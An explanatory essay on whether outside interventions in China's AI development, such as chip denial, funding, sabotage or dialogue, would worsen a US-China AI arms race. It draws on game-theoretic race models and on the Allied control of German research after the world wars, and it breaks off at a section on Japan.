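# Outside interventions in a rival state's AI development and the risk of an arms race

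## What counts as an intervention and what counts as an arms race

States have often tried to change how a rival develops a dangerous technology. Occupying armies have closed laboratories, foreign donors have paid scientists, exporters have withheld machines, air forces have bombed reactors, and diplomats have negotiated limits. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, now face the same choices over artificial intelligence (AI). If outsiders weakened, funded or reformed China's AI institutions, would an arms race between the two countries become more or less likely?

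Outside intervention could plausibly either restrain an arms race or encourage one. A rival with fewer chips and researchers is less able to race, but a government that discovers foreign interference in its laboratories has a reason to spend more on them and hide their results. The effect depends largely on the type of intervention and on whether China is already racing.

### Five kinds of intervention

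An external intervention is a deliberate act by one state, or by bodies based in it, to change another state's research institutions, funding, inputs or rules. China may well react when the US government helps American companies build data centres, but that help is not an intervention in China. A speech about winning the AI race is not an intervention either, though it can have some of the same effects.

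| Kind | What the outside state does | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed reform | Closes, splits or rewrites the charter of research bodies | Institutions and rules | Allied control of German and Japanese research after 1945 |
| Funding | Pays scientists or laboratories, usually for work it prefers | Money | Western grants to former Soviet weapons scientists after 1991 |
| Denial | Withholds chips, equipment, money, knowledge or people | Inputs the rival still needs | US limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China |
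| Sabotage or attack | Damages the project, covertly or openly | Inputs the rival already has | Israel's air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 |
| Dialogue | Exchanges information and negotiates limits | Beliefs, and through them rules | US-China talks on AI |

These kinds of intervention overlap. A grant with conditions is partly a reform, and in a country like China, which no foreign power occupies, conditions on money or access are about as close as an outsider can get to imposing reform. A threat of sabotage affects the rival state's beliefs before anyone damages a machine.

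Governments also combine these measures. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government keep American technology and resources out of China's AI development, open diplomatic channels with China on AI, and rehearse when and how it might step in to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Officials in Beijing would receive all of these signals together and have to decide which one to believe.

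### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competition in which each side speeds up its development of a militarily important technology because the other does. Two countries that both spend more on AI every year for unrelated reasons, such as selling cloud services or automating factories, are not in an arms race. The test is whether one side would ease off if the other slowed down.

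Ordinary commercial competition does not meet this definition, even when it is fierce. Companies compete for customers, who mostly benefit. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) granted that races speed up innovation, which is welcome when the product is useful and safe, but denied that general AI is such a product. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, distinguishes economic competition from the feared AI race by what the rivals hope to gain. Economic rivals want a bigger market share, while rivals in the feared AI race hope for a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Mateusz finds that Americans who spoke of an "AI race" left it unclear for years which of the two they meant, and that the stronger meaning became prominent only in 2024.

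Two states can slide into such a race even if neither wants one. This happens through the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes its rival less safe and provokes a response. Suppose the United States builds powerful AI to protect its networks. Chinese planners cannot tell whether it is for defense or the first stage of an attack, so they build too. American planners take the Chinese build-up as proof that they were right to worry, so they build faster, and each side sees its own steps as defensive.

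AI makes this trap especially hard to escape. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. The stakes make the trap worse. Some writers hold that the first state to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, could take over the world. That possibility alone could set off a race, whether or not the claim is true.

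CNAS wrote its study to help American policymakers prepare, but the study set off a small reaction of this kind. In *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times took the study's discussion of force as "a preview of how terrifying US tech pressure on China could become".

Arms-race risk is the chance that such a competition starts or intensifies, and the harm that follows. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers. A country that races may lose, provoke a war (possibly a nuclear one), or build an AI system that nobody controls. Racing adds to the third danger because it leaves less time and money for alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. They also expect a race to increase secrecy, which would reduce public debate about the risks.

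### Four channels from intervention to race

An intervention can raise or lower the risk of an arms race by changing the capability gap, the rival's motive to invest, how much each side can see of the other, or the strength of domestic groups that favour restraint.

The capability gap is the distance between the leader's and the follower's best systems, in months or on some stated measure. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by several months or more (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Denial and sabotage are attempts to change this gap. The standard argument for widening it is that a larger lead gives the leader time to slow down for safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that the size of US companies'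 lead over authoritarian regimes limits how far democracies can slow down.

But how big a lead is big enough? Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes putting that question to people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, infers from American policy that the working answer is "the larger, the better". If that is right, a wider gap buys no slowdown at all, because no gap ever counts as sufficient. It may also frighten the follower. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have in the past gone to war to prevent it, as Rendall and colleagues note. (Formal models of technology races try to say when a wider gap calms the competition and when it heats it up.)

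A rival's motive to invest is separate from its ability to do so. Denial strengthens the motive by showing the target that depending on foreigners is dangerous, and sabotage does so more harshly. Outside funding can weaken it by making peaceful work the better career. Even warnings about safety can have odd effects on motive. Mint's *AI race*, an opinion column in the Indian business daily, quotes Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

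Visibility matters because planners assume the worst about what they cannot see. Outsiders can currently see a fair amount of Chinese AI because, as Chan observes, many Chinese laboratories release detailed technical reports and models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Joint research and foreign grants add to this visibility by putting people in one another's laboratories. A laboratory that had lost a data centre to foreign hackers would have good reason to stop publishing. Covert action can reduce visibility for both sides, since a government may enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its systems.

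Each country, including China, also has people who would like to go slower. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document of September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether it could exceed human control. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further and warned that AI could come to threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

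Pressure from outside can undercut such people. Beijing has already called some of the warnings "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slower pace as an attempt to hold China back. A Chinese official who argues for caution while Washington tightens an embargo therefore presumably risks appearing to help Washington. American advocates of restraint face a similar problem. The Trump administration, among others, cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate, and Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any attempt to regulate the speed of development.

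US controls on AI chips can affect two channels in opposite directions. Chan says they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term because Chinese laboratories struggle to get large amounts of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems). That widens the capability gap. The controls also act through the motive channel, because they shocked the Chinese leadership into a national effort to make its own chips. Chan thinks they may speed China's chip development over the medium and long term. An assessment after one year could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one after ten.

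### Is China racing?

American officials have mostly spoken as though the race were a fact. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House titled its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to the Biden administration, where officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever had it first dominate permanently. Some academic work also assumes that there is a race. The introduction to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with the RAND Corporation, predicts that the race between the leading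 powers will intensify.

The official case is weakest in its evidence about China. Mateusz reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely noticed the Commission cited nothing to support its claims that the Chinese government intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They doubt that even the United States is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

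Spending also suggests that China is not running a crash programme. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But Chinese companies have less capital and fewer chips to buy, so their spending reflects what China can do as much as what it wants to do. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and public services.

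Others disagree, partly because they read the same document differently. Chan cites China's "AI Plus" initiative as proof of this practical bent. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, treats the plan as one of the texts that made AGI part of China's modernisation programme, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study of a single city, suggests how both could be true. According to the study, local projects that expose AI to real-world problems also support China's progress towards general AI. On that view, China's focus on adoption is not evidence that it is indifferent to AGI.

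Chinese companies, too, say more about AGI than they used to. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that a growing number of start-ups and members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences name AGI as their goal. One of its main sources, the head of the AI company Z.ai, spoke just before his firm went public, and ChinaTalk concedes that sceptics may see his remarks as a sales pitch. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

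CNAS takes a position in between, which seems the fairest summary of the evidence. It considered four interpretations of China's approach and concluded that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

Part of this dispute is over whether Chinese companies want AGI, which does not settle whether China is in an arms race, since they could want it for the profits. Evidence that China speeds up because the United States does would settle it, but there is little of that for frontier AI. The clearest case of China speeding up in reaction to the United States is in semiconductors, where Chan himself speaks of a "Manhattan Project-like program". There, China was reacting to American efforts to deny it the technology rather than to the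 speed of American progress.

### How an intervention can start a race

If China is not racing, an intervention meant to prevent a race can start one. Mateusz calls the Commission's proposal a possible self-fulfilling prophecy because an American crash programme could lead China to start its own. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. In 2013, Tomasik was already asking whether it was wise to discuss AI arms races in public, since doing so might give governments the idea. He decided that the danger was small because the basic idea was too well known to contain.

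The best reply from those who favour racing is that China would race anyway, in which case American restraint gains nothing and pressure does no harm. Whether this is true matters most, because the chance of a race without an intervention limits how much the intervention can raise or lower the risk. Let *p* be the chance of a race without the intervention and *q* the chance with it, so the intervention changes the risk by *q* − *p*. If *p* is 0.9, the intervention can add at most 0.1 to the risk and remove up to 0.9. If *p* is 0.2, it can add up to 0.8 and remove at most 0.2. These numbers are only illustrations, and they leave out how an intervention can speed up or slow an existing race. People who agree about everything an embargo does to Chinese laboratories can still disagree about whether to impose one, because they start from different estimates of *p*.

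Nobody knows *p*. The evidence above suggests it is well short of certainty, which leaves plenty of room for backfire, meaning that an intervention makes the rival invest more, hide more or bargain less than it otherwise would have. *p* may also be rising, since Chinese interest in AGI seems stronger in late 2026 than it was at the start of 2025. American pressure might have caused that, but so might continued improvements in the technology, and it is hard to separate the two explanations while the pressure continues.

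## What models of technology races predict when a rival is slowed or helped

Formal models can show which way a change in the capability gap pushes each side, given certain assumptions, but they can't show how likely China is to race if left alone. The models below come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Solving one means finding an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. An intervention that slows or helps the follower changes the gap and may also change the equilibrium.

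### Trading safety for speed

Most later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, each side has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a side down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the side with the higher performance always wins. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each side values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η (eta) is the enmity between the two sides. At η = 1, a side considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

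*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats this model as a special case of a broader one and restates its solution for rivals who can see each other's capabilities. The leader gives up just enough safety to match the follower's performance. Its safety is Δ/η, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead. With η = 0.9 and a lead of 0.3, safety is 0.33, so the chance of disaster is two in three. Doubling the lead to 0.6 cuts that chance to one in three, and with a lead of 0.9 the leader takes no risk.

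In this model, slowing the follower makes the race safer, and helping it makes the race more dangerous. Even the follower benefits from being slowed, because it would lose anyway and prefers to lose to a careful winner. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the follower has no chance of winning and cannot respond to an embargo by spending more.

### A worked example with an uncertain winner

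Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, give the follower a chance. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A pause here means putting safety first, so a state that pauses can still get there, but more slowly and without the risk of losing control. If both pause, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

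where Δ is its lead and σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The same lead is worth less when nobody knows the way. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. In return it gains speed. At σ = 0.1, one of the values in the paper, racing against a rival that pauses is worth 1.5 on the scale of Δ/σ.

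A safe win is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and loss of control gives both states −C. Suppose W = 1, so the loser gets nothing, and C = 3, so loss of control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. If denial doubles Δ/σ from 1 to 2, P rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

For the follower, a win by racing is worth 0.85 − (0.15 × 3) = 0.40, compared with 1 for a safe win. If the leader pauses, racing therefore benefits the follower only if it multiplies the chance of winning by more than 2.5. Before the denial, racing raises that chance from 0.27 to 0.62, a factor of 2.3, and lowers the follower's expected payoff by 0.02. After the denial, racing raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.38, a factor of 3.2, and increases the expected payoff by 0.03. The follower becomes more willing to gamble because racing now means giving up a smaller chance of a safe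 win.

By contrast, the leader's gain from racing falls from −0.36 to −0.49 if the follower pauses, and from +0.07 to −0.15 if the follower races. The leader now prefers to pause whatever the follower does.

Before the denial, the two states were in what Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, where each would pause if it expected the other to pause and race if it expected the other to race. After it, they are in the world of Subversion, where the leader pauses and the follower races. Strictly speaking, this is no longer an arms race because only one side is speeding up, but the chance of disaster is still 5.7%, since the follower wins 38% of the time and loses control in 15% of those cases. Without the denial, the chance would have been zero if both had paused and 15% if both had raced. Denial therefore lowers the risk in this example only if the chance of a mutual race without it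 was above 38%.

A cost of 3 is close to a tipping point, however. The same formulas give these outcomes for other values of C, with the chance of disaster in brackets:

| Cost of disaster (C) | Δ/σ = 1 | Δ/σ = 2, after denial |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race (15%) | Both race (15%) |
| 1.4 to 2.8 | Both race (15%) | Only the follower races (5.7%) |
| 2.8 to 3.6 | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Only the follower races (5.7%) |
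| 3.6 to 4.3 | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) |
| Above 4.3 | Both pause (0%) | Both pause (0%) |

Denial can increase the chance of disaster only in the middle band. Everywhere else it reduces the danger or makes no difference. Giving the follower unconditional help moves the two states from the right-hand column to the left, which usually increases the danger. These results favor denial more than its critics might expect, but the calculation assumes that denial changes only the gap between the two states.

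### The size of the prize

An embargo is also a hostile act, and Roussel and colleagues count hostility as part of W. If C = 3 and Δ/σ = 1 as before, but W = 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits of a rival's safe win, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause. This remains true if the lead doubles. But if the embargo also convinces the follower that losing would mean subjection, so that W rises to 1, the follower races. The same embargo can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on what the follower infers from it about the leader's intentions.

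*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI laboratories using illustrative numbers. When they race, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing the prize for arriving first would achieve over 90% of that reduction in risk. The share falls to 69% if the starting risk is 25%, and lower still if the calculation makes each laboratory bear the full danger it creates before removing the prize. These figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of real laboratories, but the prize accounts for a large part of the racing in every case Gan reports.

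Gan finds that the race would also disappear if every laboratory published all its findings immediately. No laboratory could then pull ahead by cutting corners. Close rivals in the basic model still can, so Gan's result is consistent with that model's finding that they are the most dangerous kind. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and partial. Publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

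### Sharing technology and paying the follower

A leader might instead share some of its technology on condition that the follower stays out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyzes when such a bargain could hold. In its model, two states make discoveries at random over an indefinite period. Each discovery brings some profit and might be the breakthrough to transformative AI that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

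Under the bargain, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the follower gets tested technology without paying for the research, and both have fewer accidents than they would if they kept racing. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes.

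Whether the two states accept a deal depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a follower that is one discovery behind refuses because its chance of winning is too good to give up. When the follower is two discoveries behind, both states accept. When it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because the follower is no longer enough of a threat. Denial could therefore make a deal possible by pushing the follower from one discovery behind to two, or prevent a deal by pushing the follower from two behind to three.

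Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances bring moderate profits and the stakes of the breakthrough are high. If ordinary advances bring small profits, a wide enough gap prevents a race because a distant follower either gives up or accepts a deal. If the profits are large, no gap is wide enough to prevent a race.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works, because payment lets the gap grow. As the leader pulls away, it has less to fear from a race and less reason to keep paying. The follower expects this and plans to resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. A lump sum also fails, since the follower can take the money and race. Sharing technology keeps the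 follower close enough to punish a broken promise. In some cases, though, only payment works. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off.

In the model, the bargain can hold even if the follower is able to cheat by doing research in secret, for instance when accidents are likely or very damaging. An accident would also reveal the secret research.

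Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states gave up the pursuit of nuclear weapons and received a promise of civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban. They added the promise after other states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. Some scholars deny that the treaty was a technology bargain, and some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek and acquire weapons. A government that tried a similar approach with AI would have to consider the same risk. Stafford and Trager count abstaining from export controls as a form of sharing, so a leader with controls already in place could offer to relax them instead of handing over blueprints.

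### Whether a shared disaster restrains anyone

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off cooperating, which brings the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other's AI project, whatever the other does. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium when the two play once, and a government that sabotages its rival should expect its rival to do the same.

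In Root's model, repeated play, "wonder weapons" based on AGI and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make matters worse. Stafford and Trager's bargain, by contrast, depends on repeated play because each side must be able to punish the other later for cheating. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that accumulate and threaten the whole system, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation.

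Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also find that shared danger can produce restraint. They model two companies, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed between those limits. Whenever the better company's system gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits. If that risk is low, permanent racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is high, the reverse is true, and in between, either can happen.

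In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader slows down to let this happen, as long as it is not already too far ahead of safety research. The two then advance together at the speed of safety research. So a follower's racing can be part of a cooperative arrangement. An American official who took China's rapid catching-up as proof of an arms race, and responded by denying China technology, could wreck that arrangement.

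To pace itself, the leader needs some assurance about what its rival will do later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down earns 0.345 by racing at once and 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up. They also note that a follower that dawdles gives the leader less reason to wait for it. Presumably a follower slowed by denial would have the same effect, though they do not model this. Helping with safety research looks more promising. Faster progress on safety tends to allow pacing under more conditions and racing under fewer, although even very fast progress does not rule out racing.

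Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared disaster does not restrain anyone once a race is under way. Waiting normally protects a company from its rival's mistakes, but not if the leader's failed AI would destroy the follower too. The follower would then suffer the same harm from a disaster whether it waited or raced, so the harm cancels out of its decision and even an enormous disaster does not deter it.

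The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint makes disaster less likely. Suppose a disaster would do a state harm D, and its probability is *r* if the state races and *w* if it waits. Waiting then reduces the state's expected harm from disaster by (*r* − *w*) × D. In Tan's model *r* and *w* are equal, so the size of D does not affect the state's choice. In the worked example above, at Δ/σ = 1, a leader facing a follower that races can cut the chance of disaster from 15% to 9% by pausing, so it will pause if D is large enough. Tan attributes the difference between his model and an earlier RAND model to timing, since the RAND model covers the decision to start a race and his covers the decision to deploy during one. If he is right, warning a rival about the dangers of AI does little good late in a race unless the rival believes that its own restraint would make disaster less likely.

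### What each side can see

A wider gap can calm the two sides only if they know about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither. In their model, races in which states know neither are never more dangerous than races in which they know only their own, because states that cannot tell whether cutting corners will help are reluctant to try it. Openness is safer than secrecy when luck plays a large part in who wins, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. But it is more dangerous when a small lead is decisive, because states that learn they are close abandon safety to get ahead.

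Denying a rival technology could do particular harm where each state knows only its own strength, because weaker states then choose less safety. An embargo would push the follower to cut corners on safety, and a leader that could not see that the embargo had weakened its rival would have no reason to race less hard.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. The episode shows that a state can race to catch up with a rival that is not ahead, but it only loosely tests the model, which is about safety rather than the number of missiles.

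Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies whose new systems stay hidden for a time before release. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed and systems stay hidden for a year, a company that secretly races can gain the equivalent of six months of full-speed development before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing collapses if the delay is long enough, because the temptation to race becomes too great. Sabotage that made laboratories hide their work would lengthen the delay.

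### Whether the follower can find substitutes

In the race models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel, with their respective co-authors, each side's capability is fixed, so the follower cannot make the obvious response to denial, which is to build its own version of what it has lost. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to raise their military budgets much. That argument is weak for AI if controls on chips last for years. In the models of Stafford and Trager and of Fudenberg and Koh, the follower can catch up through its own research, but only up to a fixed speed that an embargo cannot raise.

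If the follower can build substitutes for what it is denied, the lead after some years equals the original lead, plus what the follower lost through denial, minus what it has built in response. The lead shrinks if the follower's home industry ends up better than the imports would have been. In Roussel and colleagues' model with C = 5, W = 1 and Δ/σ = 1, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause, and this remains true if denial doubles the lead. But if the follower responds to the embargo by catching up completely, a mutual race becomes a second equilibrium.

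## German and Japanese research under Allied control after the world wars

In the models above, an outsider can change a rival's resources but not the institutions that decide what to research. The victors of the two world wars could change both. After 1919 they limited Germany's arms, but the German army began to evade the limits almost at once. After 1945 they rewrote the rules for science in Germany and Japan, and restraint continued after the occupations ended, for decades in Japan's universities.

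### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and dissolved the General Staff, which planned Germany's wars. It banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. Only factories approved by the Allies could make the weapons that remained legal. The Allies sent an Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control to enforce these terms. Its officers could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked.

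Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a United Nations study of how victors have controlled the arms of defeated states, counts 33,381 inspections in Germany between 1919 and 1927. The German government had to destroy the weapons itself, whereas UN inspectors did this work in Iraq after 1991. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed nearly 5.9 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and 13,383 aeroplanes. A later five-month general inspection found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases.

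The Commission never knew how many weapons it was looking for, because German forces had disposed of or moved many of them before the inspectors arrived. It offered informers up to 2.5% of the value of anything they helped to find, which the German government had to pay. In one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The German authorities responded with passive resistance, which stopped most inspections for almost two years and left the Allies with much less information about German arms.

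The treaty also limited Germany's weapons but not its spending on developing them. Marshal Foch, the French commander, had proposed controls on military budgets and industrial investment, but the final text left them out. Germany invested heavily in military research. Its naval designers, for example, worked within a limit on warship size to produce "pocket battleships" that were unusually fast and well armed.

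Other German military work moved abroad. The Soviet Union needed military know-how, and the German army needed somewhere to test forbidden weapons and train men to use them. The two armies set up tank work at Kazan, poison gas experiments at Saratov and pilot training at Lipetsk. The German company Junkers built aircraft in the Soviet Union, while German submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The Commission could inspect anywhere in Germany, but it could not inspect these foreign sites. German officers also hid the extent of the work from their own government, so even a minister who wanted to cooperate could not have told the inspectors everything.

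In late 1926 German Social Democrats leaked details of the Soviet work to the *Manchester Guardian*. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the Commission anyway. It left on 31 January 1927, according to the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, an annotated text of the treaty. Hansard's *Peace Treaties (Disarmament)* records that the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, assured Parliament in 1928 that the results were "on the whole satisfactory and adequate". But the Commission had found hidden arms, new fortifications and army training whose final object was war, according to Papers Past's *Germany’s Obligations*, a 1933 news report summarising findings that the Allies had kept secret since 1927.

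The Allies had political reasons to overlook German violations. A British member of the Commission, Brigadier Morgan, claimed that they withdrew it to secure the Locarno Pact of 1925, which was meant to settle relations between Germany and its western neighbours. Tanner adds that by then the Allies feared a German-Soviet alliance more than the violations. The controls had helped to create that danger by giving the two armies a reason to work together.

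It is harder to say whether Versailles backfired overall. General Groener, a former German defence minister, argued in 1933 that the ban on conscription had driven young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis, though he had an obvious interest in blaming the treaty. Tanner comes close to his view, concluding that German humiliation eventually outweighed any gain in security. But he doubts that the secret training of soldiers mattered much, since even fully mobilised, these forces would have been smaller than France's active army and lacked heavy weapons. The secret research and testing mattered more because they kept German industry from falling behind. The treaty therefore limited Germany's forces for more than a decade, but left the country with the knowledge and a stronger motive to rebuild them.

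Tanner mostly blames the Allies for not keeping a promise. The treaty presented German disarmament as the first step towards limiting the arms of all nations, but the other nations never took the next step.

### Germany after 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies occupied all of Germany and regulated research directly. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed the country jointly through the Allied Control Council. The Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), usually called Law No. 25, applied to all four occupation zones. The Council wanted to end military research, control any work that could create "a war potential" and steer the rest towards peaceful uses.

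The law treated applied research, which turns knowledge into products, more harshly than fundamental research. The Allied Control Council banned all applied work on nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines, ships, electronic encryption, radar and the remote control of vehicles. Laboratories needed written permission to work on a second list of civilian technologies with military uses, such as ball bearings, synthetic rubber, synthetic oil and electronic valves. Fundamental research in the banned fields was legal if the laboratory gave notice and described where the work might lead.

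Even peaceful fundamental research was illegal if it needed installations that would be valuable for military research because of their size or special construction. An inspector could therefore look for a big machine without judging a scientist's intentions. Governments that wanted to limit AI research could similarly look for large clusters of chips.

The Allied Control Council required every laboratory to hold a licence and admit inspectors. Laboratories also had to submit annual reports in language "as non-technical" as possible, lists of equipment and, on request, full accounts. The most serious violations carried the death penalty. The paperwork was useful beyond enforcement, and the CIA's *Research Establishments*, an intelligence notice, lists a complete set of reports from laboratories in the American zone as available on loan from the agency's library.

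The Allied Control Council ordered the removal of senior officials and scientists who had been active Nazis, but it did not dismiss people for past weapons work. The victors wanted to use that expertise themselves. Under Operation Paperclip, the United States recruited about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists, including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and much of his team. In October 1946 the Soviets moved more than 2,000 specialists east, many of them against their will. Both countries used German engineers and captured designs in their first large missiles. Rocket research, now a crime in Germany, continued in two countries that were becoming enemies. The controls may have reduced the danger from Germany, but the transfer of its scientists contributed to a larger arms race between those two countries.

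The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's leading research organisation, shows how much the reform depended on local cooperation. American officials thought that its closeness to the Nazi regime made it a threat to peace. In August 1946, according to the Max Planck Society's *The beginnings of a research giant*, the Soviet and French delegates approved a draft law to disband it, but the British did not. Bertie Blount, a chemist in the British occupation administration, suggested re-founding it under another name. Max Planck, the 88-year-old physicist who had led it until 1937, let the new society use his name. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, hesitated for a long time before agreeing to the plan and became the new society's president.

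The Max Planck Society began in the British zone that September, ready to take over the old organisation's staff and property. The Americans dropped their objections in 1947. Oexle's *British Roots of the Max Planck Gesellschaft* describes how the society re-formed in February 1948 to cover the British and American zones, as a body of "free research institutes" belonging to neither the state nor industry. Institutes in the French zone could join from July 1949. According to MacTutor's *The Max Planck Society for the Advancement of Science*, the Allies never carried out their decision to dissolve the old society, which wound itself up only in 1960. German scientists accepted a new name and charter and in return kept most of their institutes and colleagues.

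In 1957 leading West German physicists signed a public statement opposing nuclear weapons for the West German army and refusing to help make them. Five of the signatories, including Hahn, were members of the Max Planck Society. Their own government wanted the weapons, so their restraint was no longer simply obedience to an occupier.

The occupation rules in the Federal Register (1949) let the Western powers keep authority over disarmament, "including related fields of scientific research", after West Germany gained its own government. The Korean War persuaded those powers that they needed German soldiers. From 1954 they rearmed West Germany under the supervision of the Western European Union, an alliance that West Germany joined. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that his country would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Tanner notes that the alliance's controls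 on German rearmament ended only in 1986. West German restraint therefore coexisted with foreign supervision for about thirty years.

### Japan after 1945

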